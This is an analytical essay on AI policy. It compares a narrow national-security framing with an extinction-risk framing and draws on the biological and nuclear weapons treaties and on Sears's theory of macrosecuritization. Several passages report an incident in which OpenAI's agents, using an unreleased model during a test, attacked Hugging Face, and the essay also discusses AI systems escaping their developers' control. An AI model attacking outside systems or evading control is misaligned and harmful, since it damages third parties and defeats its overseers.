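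Legislators can respond faster to a real incident than to a test. Lieu and Moran introduced their AI Kill Switch Act on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in the Hugging Face attack, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of the most powerful systems and would set penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. But it applies only to systems that companies offer to others and to incidents outside structured testing. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were using an unreleased model inside a test, so the bill would probably not have covered the incident that inspired it. The bill was still in committee in late November.

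The same attack made the more extreme dangers easier for voters to believe. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups with conservative and liberal men and women, held in July and August. The first script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Altman and Amodei did. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In the second round, an account of the Hugging Face attack, which most participants had not heard of, replaced the appeal to the three executives. Many participants were horrified, and they no longer saw the future dangers as implausible scaremongering.

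Engagious also changed other parts of the script between rounds, including an open acknowledgement that the danger sounds like science fiction, so the test can't isolate the effect of any one change. The summary also gives no figures. Participants in the first round had supported the six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so belief in the danger may add less support than campaigners expect.

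### A human adversary

The June order fits this explanation well, since Lutnick restricted "foreign persons" and relied partly on a rule about foreign military intelligence. The British institute's change of name also fits because, as Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* notes, English speakers use "safety" for possible failures and "security" for possible attacks. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) argues that rivalry with China makes American audiences receptive to security claims about commercial AI, and cites controls on chip exports and visas for Chinese researchers. Security agencies can also classify information, which gives them some control over what the audience hears.

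Policymakers have acted on AI risks that don't require a hostile person. California's law has a clause about models that evade control, and Biden's order made companies disclose tests of whether a model could replicate itself.

Having an adversary may even make people less willing to restrain AI. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a survey in nine countries, found that people who saw more risk in AI were more supportive of military AI, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Perhaps people who think a technology is dangerous want their own side to have it, or perhaps some respondents who rated the risk highly meant only that AI is important. If the first explanation is right, a warning about China could lead to both an export control and a faster arms program. An adversary therefore helps explain the form of the June order, but is a poor predictor of duties on developers.

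### The dispute over whether extinction is plausible

Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues made the sceptics' case in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a response to the 2023 extinction statement. They accept that AI could contribute to millions of deaths, for example through a faulty system connected to nuclear weapons, but they think it very unlikely that a superintelligent AI would wipe out humanity. AI depends on people for electricity, chips and data centers. Before it could do without people, somebody would have to automate mining, shipping, power plants and chip factories, and robotics is developing far more slowly than software. They argue that people could see the danger and intervene at each major step, and at any decision to give AI control over weapons of mass destruction.

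El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, questions an earlier part of the argument. He challenges each step in the usual forecast of extinction, in which AI rapidly improves itself, becomes superintelligent and then pursues aims that are fatal to people.

The checkpoints are the strongest part of the sceptics' case, but they help only if somebody is watching and willing to stop. The Hugging Face attack is very far from an automated economy, but it weakens the assumption that developers will keep control at every step. An AI that depended on people would have a reason to keep them alive, but not to let them overrule it. The argument from dependence therefore does not rule out permanent loss of control, which is part of the extinction framing.

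Richards and colleagues also compare the extinction warning to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because hell, however unlikely, would be infinitely bad. If a loss is infinite, any probability above zero makes it outweigh everything else. Richards and colleagues think most researchers reject this reasoning, since researchers who accepted it would want to stop AI research altogether.

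The title of *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to a *Nature* editorial that had dismissed talk of AI doomsday, sums up the usual answer that the larger the possible harm, the lower the probability at which it deserves attention. This argument does not require an infinite loss or a tiny probability. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) cites a survey of machine learning researchers in which the median respondent gave a 5 percent chance that human-level AI would lead to outcomes such as extinction. Most people would not board an aircraft that had a 5 percent chance of crashing. Sceptics can fairly reply that the figure is only the median of researchers' guesses.

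This disagreement among experts gives officials a reason to do nothing, and Trump, who can veto any bill, called the danger a hoax. But he did not cite their disagreement, so it is unclear whether more agreement would have changed his mind. Officials have also acted on disputed claims about weapons, as with DNA screening.

Experts also do not agree that weapons are the main danger. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an international survey, 272 experts each chose the three risks out of 24 that worried them most for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, but only 26.8 percent chose them, just ahead of the 23.5 percent who chose the centralization of power. Because each expert could choose only three risks, those who left weapons out may still consider them serious. Still, governments acted on weapons without waiting for a consensus.

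### How the framings affect the public

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct comparison of the two framings. It reports an October 2025 survey of 1,063 Americans about 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly selected messages.

Messages about jobs and children did best overall, and those about existential risk did worst. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had modest success, mainly with Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that the existential messages did poorly because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and find it hard to relate to a danger nobody has experienced. They acknowledge that they have no direct evidence that these mechanisms apply to AI. They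 also work for campaign and policy groups, and three messages per theme are too few to tell whether the theme or the wording was weak.

The method measures only which messages people find more compelling than others, and people can still agree with the less compelling ones. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a July 2023 poll of 1,001 US voters in which 70 percent agreed with the wording of the extinction statement. In a survey the following year, only about 40 percent of Harvard undergraduates agreed with it.

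The AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll even suggests the opposite. Support for federal oversight ranged from 59 to 78 percent across eight wordings and was lowest for national security testing of the most capable models. But 82 percent agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show it can be controlled. Agree-or-disagree questions tend to attract agreement, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but nothing in the poll suggests that voters would accept only the narrow framing. Republicans did respond more to security. For example, 72 percent of them supported export controls on AI, compared with 61 percent of Democrats.

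Hoes and Gilardi examined a different competition for attention, between extinction and present harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. Critics, including Richards and colleagues, had argued that attention is limited and that talk of extinction would divert it from these harms. In three preregistered experiments in 2024, 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain read five headlines about existential risk, immediate risks or the benefits of AI, or read none.

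Headlines about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing such a disaster, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. One result in the second experiment favored the critics. People who read the extinction headlines expected immediate harms to be less serious, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. That difference fell just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple tests, and it did not appear in the larger third experiment. Every group still worried more about immediate harms than about extinction.

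The commentary *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* takes this as proof that the claim about distraction is false. The experiments are evidence against the claim for ordinary readers who have just seen a few headlines. They are weak evidence about a legislature, which has limited time and staff, and they did not compare extinction with weapons or cyberattack.

Public opinion probably explains little of the gap in policy. The differences between framings are smaller in public opinion than in government measures, and the officials behind the June order did not consult voters.

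### Speaking for a nation or for humanity

Securitization theory focuses most on the remaining explanation, that a state can act for a nation but no authority can act for humanity. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells provide the most systematic evidence on how people speak for nations and for humanity. They marked passages in their 25 American texts, including press articles from CNN and *The New York Times*, with 30 codes, taking the first from securitization theory and adding others after a first round of reading. "Security" was the most common code with 1,367 passages, followed by "risk" with 1,135, while "threat" had 383 and "adversary" 255.

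They used the codes and a close reading to sort the texts into three ways of talking:

| Way of talking | How it presents AI | Response it supports | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | A direct danger to the survival of something valued | Defense, if necessary in secret or without the usual limits | 2019 interim report of the National Security Commission on AI, with 696 references to China |
| Risk | A source of conditions that could lead to harm | Precautions and safety margins | Biden's 2023 order |
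| Ordinary politics | Something to govern like other matters | Trade-offs with other goods | A 2024 State Department statement |

Militarization accounted for 10.67 percent of the coded passages in the commission's report and 1.6 percent in Biden's order, while regulation accounted for 3.34 percent in the report and 20.32 percent in the order. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think a body's mandate influences how it talks, so a commission on national security will tend to find adversaries.

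Technical organizations, unlike government bodies, were mostly concerned with humanity as a whole. The clearest examples are three statements in which scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings, warned of catastrophic risks to humanity and called for international governance. Among the exceptions, Aschenbrenner wanted in his essay to protect the "free world" from rivals such as China, and Project 2025, a conservative policy program, also treated China as the problem.

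The study's choice of texts may have produced part of this result. Its search of government websites was for documents that explicitly connected AI with national security, technological risks or emerging threats, so it is not surprising that many were about national security. The technical organizations in the sample included the Center for AI Safety, which is best known for warning about extinction. The coding also depends on judgement. The study classes the extinction statement as threat language because it mentions extinction and nuclear war, but the statement's vocabulary of risk management could support the opposite choice. The article was submitted in November 2024, so it does not cover Trump's second term.

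Even a perfect sample of how people talked would not show why governments acted. The best case for studying that is the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members could veto a response to Altman and Amodei's briefing. American voters are also divided. In a Fox News (2026) poll of 1,002 registered voters in May, 51 percent wanted the United States to coordinate with other countries on AI regulation and 49 percent wanted it to act independently.

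However, most attempts to act on the extinction framing failed before they reached any international body. Congress could pass Sanders's ban for companies in the United States without UN approval, and extinction would kill Americans too. Britain, acting alone, included humanity in its institute's original mission. The lack of a world authority therefore explains little about why national governments did so much less about extinction than about weapons. It would matter more once a government accepted the warning and found that its own companies were only part of the problem. Amodei's critics already make this point about a speed limit that would not bind China.

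## Earlier cases: biological and nuclear weapons

Governments have had to choose before between acting for humanity and acting only for themselves. Nathan Sears, a Canadian scholar of international relations, compared ten dangers that people had presented as threats to the whole species in the doctoral dissertation he finished shortly before his death in 2023. Biological and nuclear weapons are the most useful of the ten for examining whether concern for a nation leads to concern for humanity, because governments signed treaties on both and historians know a good deal about what officials privately wanted.

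### Ten threats to the species

Sears's ten cases were international control of atomic energy, the spread of nuclear weapons, biological weapons, the ozone hole, nuclear winter (the cooling that could follow if smoke from burning cities blocked sunlight), global warming, the prohibition of nuclear weapons, AI, the climate emergency and biodiversity loss. In each, he examined attempts at macrosecuritization, which here means making security claims on behalf of all humanity. He counted an attempt as a failure if someone with a reasonable claim to authority called the danger existential and proposed extraordinary action, but states did too little to reduce the danger.

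He found at least partial success in four cases: the spread of nuclear weapons, biological weapons, the ozone hole and nuclear winter. The other six were failures.

Sears argues that two views of security compete inside each great power. One is that humanity is in danger and the powers must restrain themselves together, and the other is that the nation is in danger from a rival. Macrosecuritization fails when the second view prevails and, in the words of the abstract reproduced in *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, "fear of 'the Other' outweighs fear of an existential threat". Sears thought the outcome depends on how stable the distribution of power is, how strong each view's advocates are at home and what interests they have, and what political leaders believe about the threat. He tested this in detail on atomic energy from 1942 to 1946, the Biological Weapons Convention from 1968 to 1972, and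 AI since 2014.

Some of the four successes are doubtful. In *Nathan Sears*, a colleague's tribute, Belfield (2023) asks whether the biological convention should count, given that the Soviet Union cheated on it. Nuclear winter is an odd success too, because interest in it faded but the danger will remain as long as the large arsenals do. Johns Hopkins APL's *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?* (2024) finds that interest faded mainly because the Cold War ended, but also because the proposed policies were impractical and scientists had mixed their findings with politics.

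Sears's explanation also risks being circular. The easiest way to tell whether the national story prevailed in Washington or Moscow is to check whether the government built the weapon, but that is the outcome the story is meant to explain. Evidence of what leaders thought before they decided would avoid this problem, and the two weapons cases provide some.

Sears assumed that security for humanity would be good, and Hobson and Corry criticize him for portraying it too positively. In a conversation that Belfield recalls, Sears himself asked "who defines 'humanity' and for what ends?" and admitted that his work overlooked differences between communities. The question matters for the treaties below because a handful of powerful governments mostly decided the answer.

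### Why Nixon gave up biological weapons

The United States had been developing biological weapons for more than 25 years when President Richard Nixon ordered a review of the program in May 1969, at the request of his defense secretary, Melvin Laird. Scientific advisers told the White House that the weapons acted slowly, depended on the weather and might infect friendly troops. The country also had nuclear weapons to deter a biological attack. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep the program but had trouble describing a war in which the weapons would be decisive.

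Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who advised Nixon's aide Henry Kissinger, also argued that the United States had an interest in keeping weapons of mass destruction expensive. Germ weapons were potentially much cheaper than nuclear ones, so by perfecting them the United States would show poorer states how to threaten it.

Nixon also had political reasons, at home and abroad, to renounce germ weapons. In March 1968, thousands of sheep had died near an Army test site in Utah after a nerve gas trial, and foreign governments were criticizing the American use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. Renouncing germ weapons could win him credit without requiring him to give up the chemicals he was using.

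President Nixon announced on November 25, 1969 that the United States would renounce biological weapons. He said that they had "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences" and might cause global epidemics and harm future generations. He added that mankind already carried in its hands "too many of the seeds of its own destruction". This is close to the language of the extinction framing, and Nixon was using it to announce an actual policy.

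Nixon's speechwriter William Safire recalled him saying in private that if anyone used germs against the United States, he would respond with nuclear weapons. Nixon was giving up biological weapons partly because he could rely on nuclear weapons, a larger threat to mankind.

Appeals on behalf of more than one nation were made before the Nixon White House had calculated the national interest, which complicates the view that the calculation came first and Nixon added mankind for the speech. The governments that banned the use of germ weapons in war in the Geneva Protocol of 1925 appealed to the conscience of nations. Britain proposed a separate treaty on biological weapons in August 1968, nine months before Nixon's review began, and in July 1969 a group of experts reported to the UN Secretary-General on what chemical and biological weapons could do to whole populations.

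Both kinds of argument were present from the start, but they did not influence the decision equally. The best evidence is Nixon's treatment of chemical weapons. In the same announcement, he promised not to use lethal chemicals first but kept a stockpile for retaliation because the armed forces thought it useful, even though public revulsion at poison gas was at least as strong as at germs. The comparison is imperfect, since gas does not spread from person to person and so threatens humanity less. Still, it suggests that military value decided which weapons he gave up, while concern for mankind helped him explain the choice and propose it to others.

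### A convention without inspectors

The Soviet Union at first opposed a treaty on biological weapons alone, arguing that governments should ban chemical weapons at the same time. It gave way in March 1971. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature on April 10, 1972, and came into force in March 1975. According to the Virtual Biosecurity Center, the convention was the first disarmament treaty after the Second World War to do away with an entire class of weapons of mass destruction, and it made no exception for a preferred group of countries.

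In the preamble to the Biological Weapons Convention, the parties said they were determined "for the sake of all mankind" to exclude the possibility that anyone would use germs as weapons, which makes humanity the referent object. The operative articles are weaker. Article I, quoted in E-International Relations' *The Threat of Biological Weapons*, bans germs and toxins whose type or amount cannot be justified by a peaceful use such as medicine or protection. Because the ban depends on purpose, finding the equipment or bacteria is not enough for an inspector to identify a violation. A vaccine factory and a weapons factory can use the same fermenters and grow the same bacteria.

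The drafters avoided the problem by not providing for inspectors. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the United States and the Soviet Union each had a veto.

The Soviet government signed and ratified the Biological Weapons Convention, then expanded its biological weapons program. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organization that developed weapons in secret, and the program as a whole came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the Russian government did not admit the truth until 1992, after the Soviet Union collapsed. Belfield calls the program the largest biological weapons program ever, and the only one with a capacity close to that of nuclear weapons.

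Ken Alibek, who helped run Biopreparat before he defected, wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. If so, the lack of inspections both let the Soviet program go undetected and left each side free to believe the worst about the other. Sears expects national security to win under that second condition.

The convention succeeded by some measures. Almost every country has joined, no government openly claims a right to germ weapons, and the United States destroyed its stocks. But the treaty failed to restrain the country with the most ambitious program, which grew during the first decade after the signing. Under Sears's own definition, which requires states to reduce the danger, one could reasonably call the 1970s and 1980s a failure.

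The gap remained after the Soviet Union collapsed. Negotiators worked on a system of inspections from the mid-1990s until 2001, when the United States rejected their draft. *From Prohibition to Prevention*, from the Indian security think tank FINS, counts nine review conferences since 1980 and says the convention entered into force "with obvious shortcomings". The Transatlantic Dialogue Center's *Global Threats of Biological Weapons and the West's Vulnerability* (2025) still lists the absence of meaningful enforcement among the main weaknesses in global biosecurity. In September 2025 Trump proposed at the United Nations that AI systems could help oversee the convention. INSS, a research institute of the US National Defense University, welcomed the idea as a milestone. However, software would face the same difficulty as a human inspector in judging what a fermenter is for.

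The convention did lead to broader controls in one respect. Its parties called it "a first possible step" towards a ban on chemical weapons and promised to continue negotiating. It took 21 years, but governments signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1993 and gave it inspectors. By then Iraq had used gas on a large scale and the Cold War was over, so the earlier treaty may have done little to produce the agreement beyond keeping the subject on the agenda.

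### The plan for international control of the atom

With nuclear weapons, the appeal to humanity came first. On June 14, 1946, ten months after the bombing of Hiroshima, the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission. In his opening, quoted in *Addressing Humanity’s failure to establish Existential Security* (Lewis-Jones, 2025), he told the delegates that they had to choose "between the quick and the dead" and that, if they failed, they would have "damned every man to be the slave of fear".

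The Baruch Plan proposed an international authority that would own or manage uranium mines and every plant capable of making bomb material, and would license and inspect less dangerous work. No country would run the dangerous stages itself, so if a government seized a plant, the others would have warning. Baruch added that the authority must be able to punish violators and that no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect them. This would have been an extraordinary measure in the full sense, since states would have given up control of the world's most important military technology at the time.

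The plan also served American interests. The United States would hand over its bombs only in stages, once the controls worked, so for some years it would have kept both the weapons and the knowledge while other countries submitted to inspection. Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed that countries first ban and destroy the weapons and then discuss controls. On July 1 the United States tested an atomic bomb at Bikini Atoll. In December the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not go ahead without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

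This fits Sears's account well. Each government could accept international control only in an order that left the other exposed in the meantime.

*Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in*, a journal article published in January 2026, builds on Sears but puts more weight on belief. *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, by the same author, explains that people in the 1940s disagreed about whether the bomb threatened humanity. Many leading scientists thought it did, President Harry Truman was only half persuaded, and Stalin seems never to have considered international control. By the time most people recognized the danger, armies, alliances and budgets had formed around the weapons and made them hard to remove. Scholars of technology call this the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology is easiest to control early on, when its effects are hardest to foresee.

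Better evidence about the bomb might have changed a lot if disbelief was the main obstacle to Baruch's plan, but it would have changed little if the obstacle was rivalry. The United States had fewer than a dozen bombs in mid-1946, far too few to end the species, so Baruch was asking governments to surrender power because of a forecast. But Stalin had rivals to fear whether or not he believed the forecast, and it is hard to imagine evidence that would have persuaded him to let foreigners manage Soviet uranium. Rivalry alone was probably enough to make the plan fail, and disbelief made failure easier.

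### The narrower treaty of 1968

In 1968 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which was much more limited than Baruch's proposal. It let the five countries that had already tested a nuclear weapon keep theirs. All other parties promised not to acquire any and to accept inspections of their nuclear material. In return they received access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise, in Article VI, that all parties would negotiate "in good faith" on ending the arms race and on disarmament.

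The drafters also cited the devastation that a nuclear war would bring "upon all mankind", but national interest explains the bargain more easily. Neither superpower wanted more countries to have the bomb, and the Soviet Union especially did not want West Germany to have it. Washington and Moscow were each thinking of their own security, and they agreed because their interests happened to coincide, which complicates Sears's contrast between the two stories.

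The treaty did fairly well at limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, and in 2026 nine do. Other things also contributed, such as American promises to defend allies. The treaty did not stop the five nuclear powers it recognized from building more weapons. The world had roughly 40,000 warheads in 1968 and about 70,000 in 1986, and has around 12,000 today.

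Critics think that the narrower aim replaced the wider one. In *The Competing Securitisation Moves of Nuclear Deterrence and Humanity’s Survival*, Lewis-Jones reports the charge that non-proliferation is a reformist answer to a revolutionary problem. It regulates who may have the weapons and so makes it seem normal that some countries do. Under deterrence, the practice of preventing attack by threatening to retaliate, states still present their rivals as the danger. Lewis-Jones wants scholars to reconsider global control of nuclear weapons, though he concedes that its prospects are marginal.

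Events in 2017 give the critics some support. That year 122 countries voted for a treaty banning nuclear weapons altogether. Vaughan (2024), in *Post-nuclear worldmaking and counter-hegemony*, sees the campaign for it as a useful first step towards imagining a world without the weapons. The United States, Britain and France declared that they would never join and, in the same statement, reaffirmed their commitment to the 1968 treaty. The older agreement gave them a respectable alternative to point to. Even without it, though, they would surely have refused to join the ban, as would Russia and China.

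There are three reasons to doubt that the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty replaced international control. First, Baruch's plan had failed two decades earlier, so the treaty cannot have caused its failure. Second, the treaty led directly to further talks. On the day it opened for signature, President Lyndon Johnson announced that the United States and the Soviet Union would discuss limits on their own missiles. Those talks produced a 1972 treaty restricting missile defenses, which Belfield considers an excellent example of great-power cooperation. Third, leaders later returned to the wider aim. At Reykjavik in October 1986, Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev discussed abolishing all their nuclear weapons. They failed because they could not agree on American missile defense, not because either thought that non-proliferation was enough.

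The treaty is most fairly described as a fallback that governments could agree on after the larger plan had failed. It did not revive that plan or prevent its revival. Calling the treaty a step towards abolition would be too generous, because the large cuts in warheads came more than 20 years later, with the end of the Cold War, and no government has offered a date for fulfilling Article VI.

More likely, the ordinary appeal of delay kept the larger plan from coming back. *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in* cites surveys from the Cold War and later in which many Americans and Russians thought a nuclear war could well kill them, yet few named it among their country's biggest problems. They saw it as distant and as something they could do nothing about. A leader with a few years in office has similar reasons to wait, because the chance of war in any one year is small.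 *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats* (Uchaev and Kvartalnov, 2024) finds from the cases of nuclear weapons and climate change that policymakers tend to "eternalize" such dangers. If a danger seems permanent, a modest treaty that manages it can look like the most anyone could reasonably want.

### The lessons for a sequence of framings

With biological weapons, arguments for protecting the nation and for protecting humanity were both present throughout. With nuclear weapons, governments moved from protecting humanity to protecting the nation. These cases give little support to the idea that officials naturally progress from smaller dangers to larger ones.

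We can learn more from the cases about when an appeal to humanity gets results. Lewis-Jones (2025) argues that concern for humanity's survival will prevail only if states come to see that survival as part of their own national security. The record supports him. Nixon could speak for mankind while the United States gave up little, whereas Baruch was asking Stalin to give up something he badly wanted. Sears treats appeals to humanity and to national security as competitors. They were in 1946, but they compete much less when restraint requires little sacrifice or when rivals want the same thing for selfish reasons.

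Treaty promises of further action also achieve less than their drafters hope. The parties to the biological convention promised to negotiate on chemical weapons and reached an agreement after 21 years, while the Non-Proliferation Treaty's promise on nuclear disarmament is still unfulfilled after 58. Neither promise had a deadline. Governments probably kept the first partly because their armed forces valued chemical weapons less than nuclear ones.

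Two cases can support only limited conclusions, and these two are not independent. They involve the same two superpowers in the same few decades, and Nixon felt able to give up biological weapons because he had nuclear ones. The comparison with AI is also limited because the weapons belonged to governments. Nixon could end the American biological program by giving orders to the Defense Department, with no private industry to compensate or investors to persuade. Companies build most advanced AI and sell it to millions of customers, so a government that wanted to stop them would have to give up far more.

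The biological case is an even weaker precedent for giving up something valuable, because Nixon's advisers doubted that the weapons would be much use in a war. Soviet leaders evidently thought they might be useful and kept making them.

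## Whether narrow framings lead to wider ones or replace them

Most of what governments have done about AI since 2023 concerns weapons and hacking. People who fear that AI could cause human extinction disagree about whether to welcome this. The stepping-stone hypothesis is that acting on the narrow framing makes governments more likely to act on the extinction framing, and the substitute hypothesis is that it makes them less likely to. The treaties on biological and nuclear weapons fit neither hypothesis well, so the case for each depends mostly on what has happened with AI.

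### How each process would work

If narrow action leads to wider action, the process begins in the agencies. An institute that tests models for help with bioweapons hires people who understand AI and gives them early access to new systems, where they may notice other dangers. Meanwhile, legislators give officials powers, such as delaying a release, that would work against almost any danger. Because epidemics and computer worms cross borders, rival governments find they share an interest in preventing them and get used to discussing AI with each other.

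A narrow framing can replace a wider one because policymakers have limited attention. A legislator who has voted for DNA screening can tell voters that she has dealt with the danger from AI. The responsible agency's mandate then becomes hard to extend beyond misuse, because its staff and tests are meant for terrorists and hackers. Once officials think the danger comes from hostile people, they soon worry most about a rival state, and they may conclude that their own country must build AI faster.

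A third possibility is that narrow framings widen from within. Loss of control is already on many narrow lists, including those in Biden's 2023 order and California's law, and legislators could put it there without believing that AI might kill everyone. When a system does escape its developer's control, officials already have a legal category for it. Legislators can then extend the duties in that category to dangers unrelated to weapons.

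| Hypothesis | Step | Prediction that could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Stepping stone | Agencies learn | Bodies that test for weapons and hacking go on to test for loss of control |
| | Officials gain powers | Officials use or extend those powers against loss of control |
| | Shared dangers bring states together | Rivals cooperate on a narrow danger, then accept limits on AI itself |
| Substitute | Narrow action satisfies attention | Legislators lose interest in wider measures after a narrow one |
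| | Mandates harden around misuse | Revised mandates drop loss of control |
| | Rivalry defines the threat | Governments restrict foreigners and leave their own developers free |
| Widening from within | Loss of control stays on the list | New laws and bills keep it beside weapons and hacking |
| | An incident makes it urgent | Legislators extend the duties attached to it after an AI system escapes |

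Both main hypotheses are about what would have happened without the narrow framing, which nobody can observe. If a wide law follows a narrow one, more capable AI models may have led to both. It is therefore easier to find evidence against a prediction in the record than to prove one.

### National measures that protect other countries

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells make the fullest argument that narrow framings lead to wider ones. They borrow Buzan and Wæver's idea that national security and humanity's security can be linked positively or negatively. The link is positive when governments agree on what the threat is and what it endangers, and negative when they see each other as the threat.

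A government that fears AI will help terrorists make a biological weapon might make developers limit what their models can do in biology, or tighten the screening of DNA orders. It would do this to protect its own citizens, but foreigners would become safer too, because an epidemic would not stop at the border. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells add that all governments want to keep their monopoly on force, which gives them a common reason to worry about AI that strengthens armed groups or becomes hard to control.

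Even a measure aimed at a rival can reduce other risks. If the United States made companies protect their model weights from Chinese spies, criminals would find the weights harder to steal too. But governments that see AI as a source of military advantage are likely to militarize it, spend more on the race and take less care. In the worst case, a government that expected a rival to gain an unbeatable lead might attack the rival's data centers.

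Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells conclude that whether officials focus on the nation or on humanity matters less than how they describe the threat and what they do about it. National measures can lead to cooperation if officials mainly fear the technology, but the same concern for the nation will hinder cooperation if they mainly fear losing to a rival.

They also think national action is a sensible first step because a government can mobilize its own agencies more easily than it can start talks among many states. They cite the Biological Weapons Convention, arguing that countries negotiated it only after dismantling their own programs out of national interest. This describes the United States fairly well, but Britain had proposed the treaty before Nixon began his review, and the Soviet Union expanded its program after signing.

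It also doesn't follow that protecting foreigners will lead to agreements with them. American DNA screening may make Brazilians safer without giving Brazil a reason to sign a treaty. It could even weaken the case for a treaty by reducing the danger the treaty would address.

### Futerman's objection and the replies

Gideon Futerman argued in 2024 that framing AI in national terms makes it harder to act for humanity. He was attacking Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, which urged the United States to win the race to superintelligence. Futerman counted 31 uses of "national security" in it and six of "humanity". He found that three of its seven uses of "existential" described a race with China and only one clearly described the danger of AI itself.

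Futerman drew on Sears's finding that appeals to humanity fail when the great powers put national security first. His explanation was that a government that fears for its nation wants military strength and a lead over its rivals, while protecting humanity from advanced AI would require governments to hold back together. Once officials believe that national survival depends on having the best AI, they will race even if nobody is racing against them, as Americans did when they feared a nonexistent "missile gap" with the Soviet Union.

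If Futerman is right, Aschenbrenner's proposal to get ahead first and then use the lead to make AI safe would be hard to carry out. Officials who had won the lead by treating AI as a matter of survival would have to convince themselves that it was safe to give some of it up. Futerman also expected secrecy to sideline scientists who worry about safety, as happened to some physicists who had worked on the atomic bomb.

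He expected national framing to speed up AI development unless officials saw the AI itself as the threat. He, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells all think that fear of the technology can support restraint and that fear of a rival undermines it. They disagree mostly about which fear will prevail once security officials are in charge.

Some readers of the essay were unconvinced. One agreed that Aschenbrenner had not shown a national race to be inevitable, but thought that cooperation did not necessarily follow either. Another asked what the alternative was if governments would accept neither a pause nor a common effort for humanity. This reader was becoming more open to working with security officials, who might have more influence with Republicans than AI safety researchers.

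The sharpest reply was that Sears defines an appeal to humanity as a failure when states do too little to reduce the danger, so saying that such failures leave the danger in place adds no information. Futerman admitted that he had worded this badly and that governments might act effectively even when an appeal to humanity had failed. He answered the question about alternatives by pointing to standards, tests and companies' safety policies, which had developed without anyone treating AI as a matter of national survival.

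The reader who looked to security officials was partly right. The June 2026 order showed that a Republican administration could act quickly on a hacking risk, but it did not make the administration more receptive to the extinction warnings that followed in September.

### National security as a reason to deregulate

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri describes a "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety rules to stay ahead of its rivals. In 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, which supporters said the country needed to avoid losing to China. The ban did not become law. OpenAI told the administration that state rules could undermine national security and proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government.

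Sometimes the same person gives the narrow warning and argues against stopping. Abiri points out that Amodei, in his 2023 testimony, warned of grave threats to national security and argued that a pause would hand power to America's adversaries. Abiri finds a similar pattern in China, where regulators dropped a plan to license all generative AI services in advance but kept strict rules on content. He acknowledges that the evidence about Chinese motives is circumstantial.

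The Regulation Sacrifice makes sense only if a lead in AI lasts, rules slow companies down a lot, and going faster makes the country safer. Abiri rejects all three assumptions. Against the first, he cites figures showing that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. He thinks a lead that shrinks so quickly is not worth the loss of safety rules. A hawk could reply that a country with such a small lead should not risk any delay.

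The third assumption matters more. If nobody can control the next generation of AI, reaching it first is no advantage. A hawk therefore has to claim that the winner can control what it builds, which people who fear extinction doubt.

Abiri wants stronger regulation for national security reasons, including bioweapons and uncontrollable AI. Security language can therefore support regulation, but it tends to block regulation when officials fear a Chinese victory most.

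### Objections to both framings

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that talk of an arms race and of extinction have together displaced an older, stricter way of deciding whether a machine is safe enough.

They trace that method to Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later on nuclear power. Starr thought engineers should estimate how likely a system is to kill people, and society, through its legislators and regulators, should decide how much risk to accept. For nuclear power he proposed an upper limit of 100 deaths a year per million people. Engineers then write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. The strictest level in one common standard allows a safety system to fail no more than once in every 10,000 times it is needed.

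Khlaaf and Myers West accuse AI companies of using this vocabulary without its limits. The companies claim, for example, that a model will not cause "large-scale catastrophe", without saying how large or how likely. Government testers, including Britain's institute, measure a model's general capabilities. Khlaaf and Myers West compare this to certifying aircraft without asking what kind they are. They fear that the armed forces will adopt unreliable models because falling behind China seems worse.

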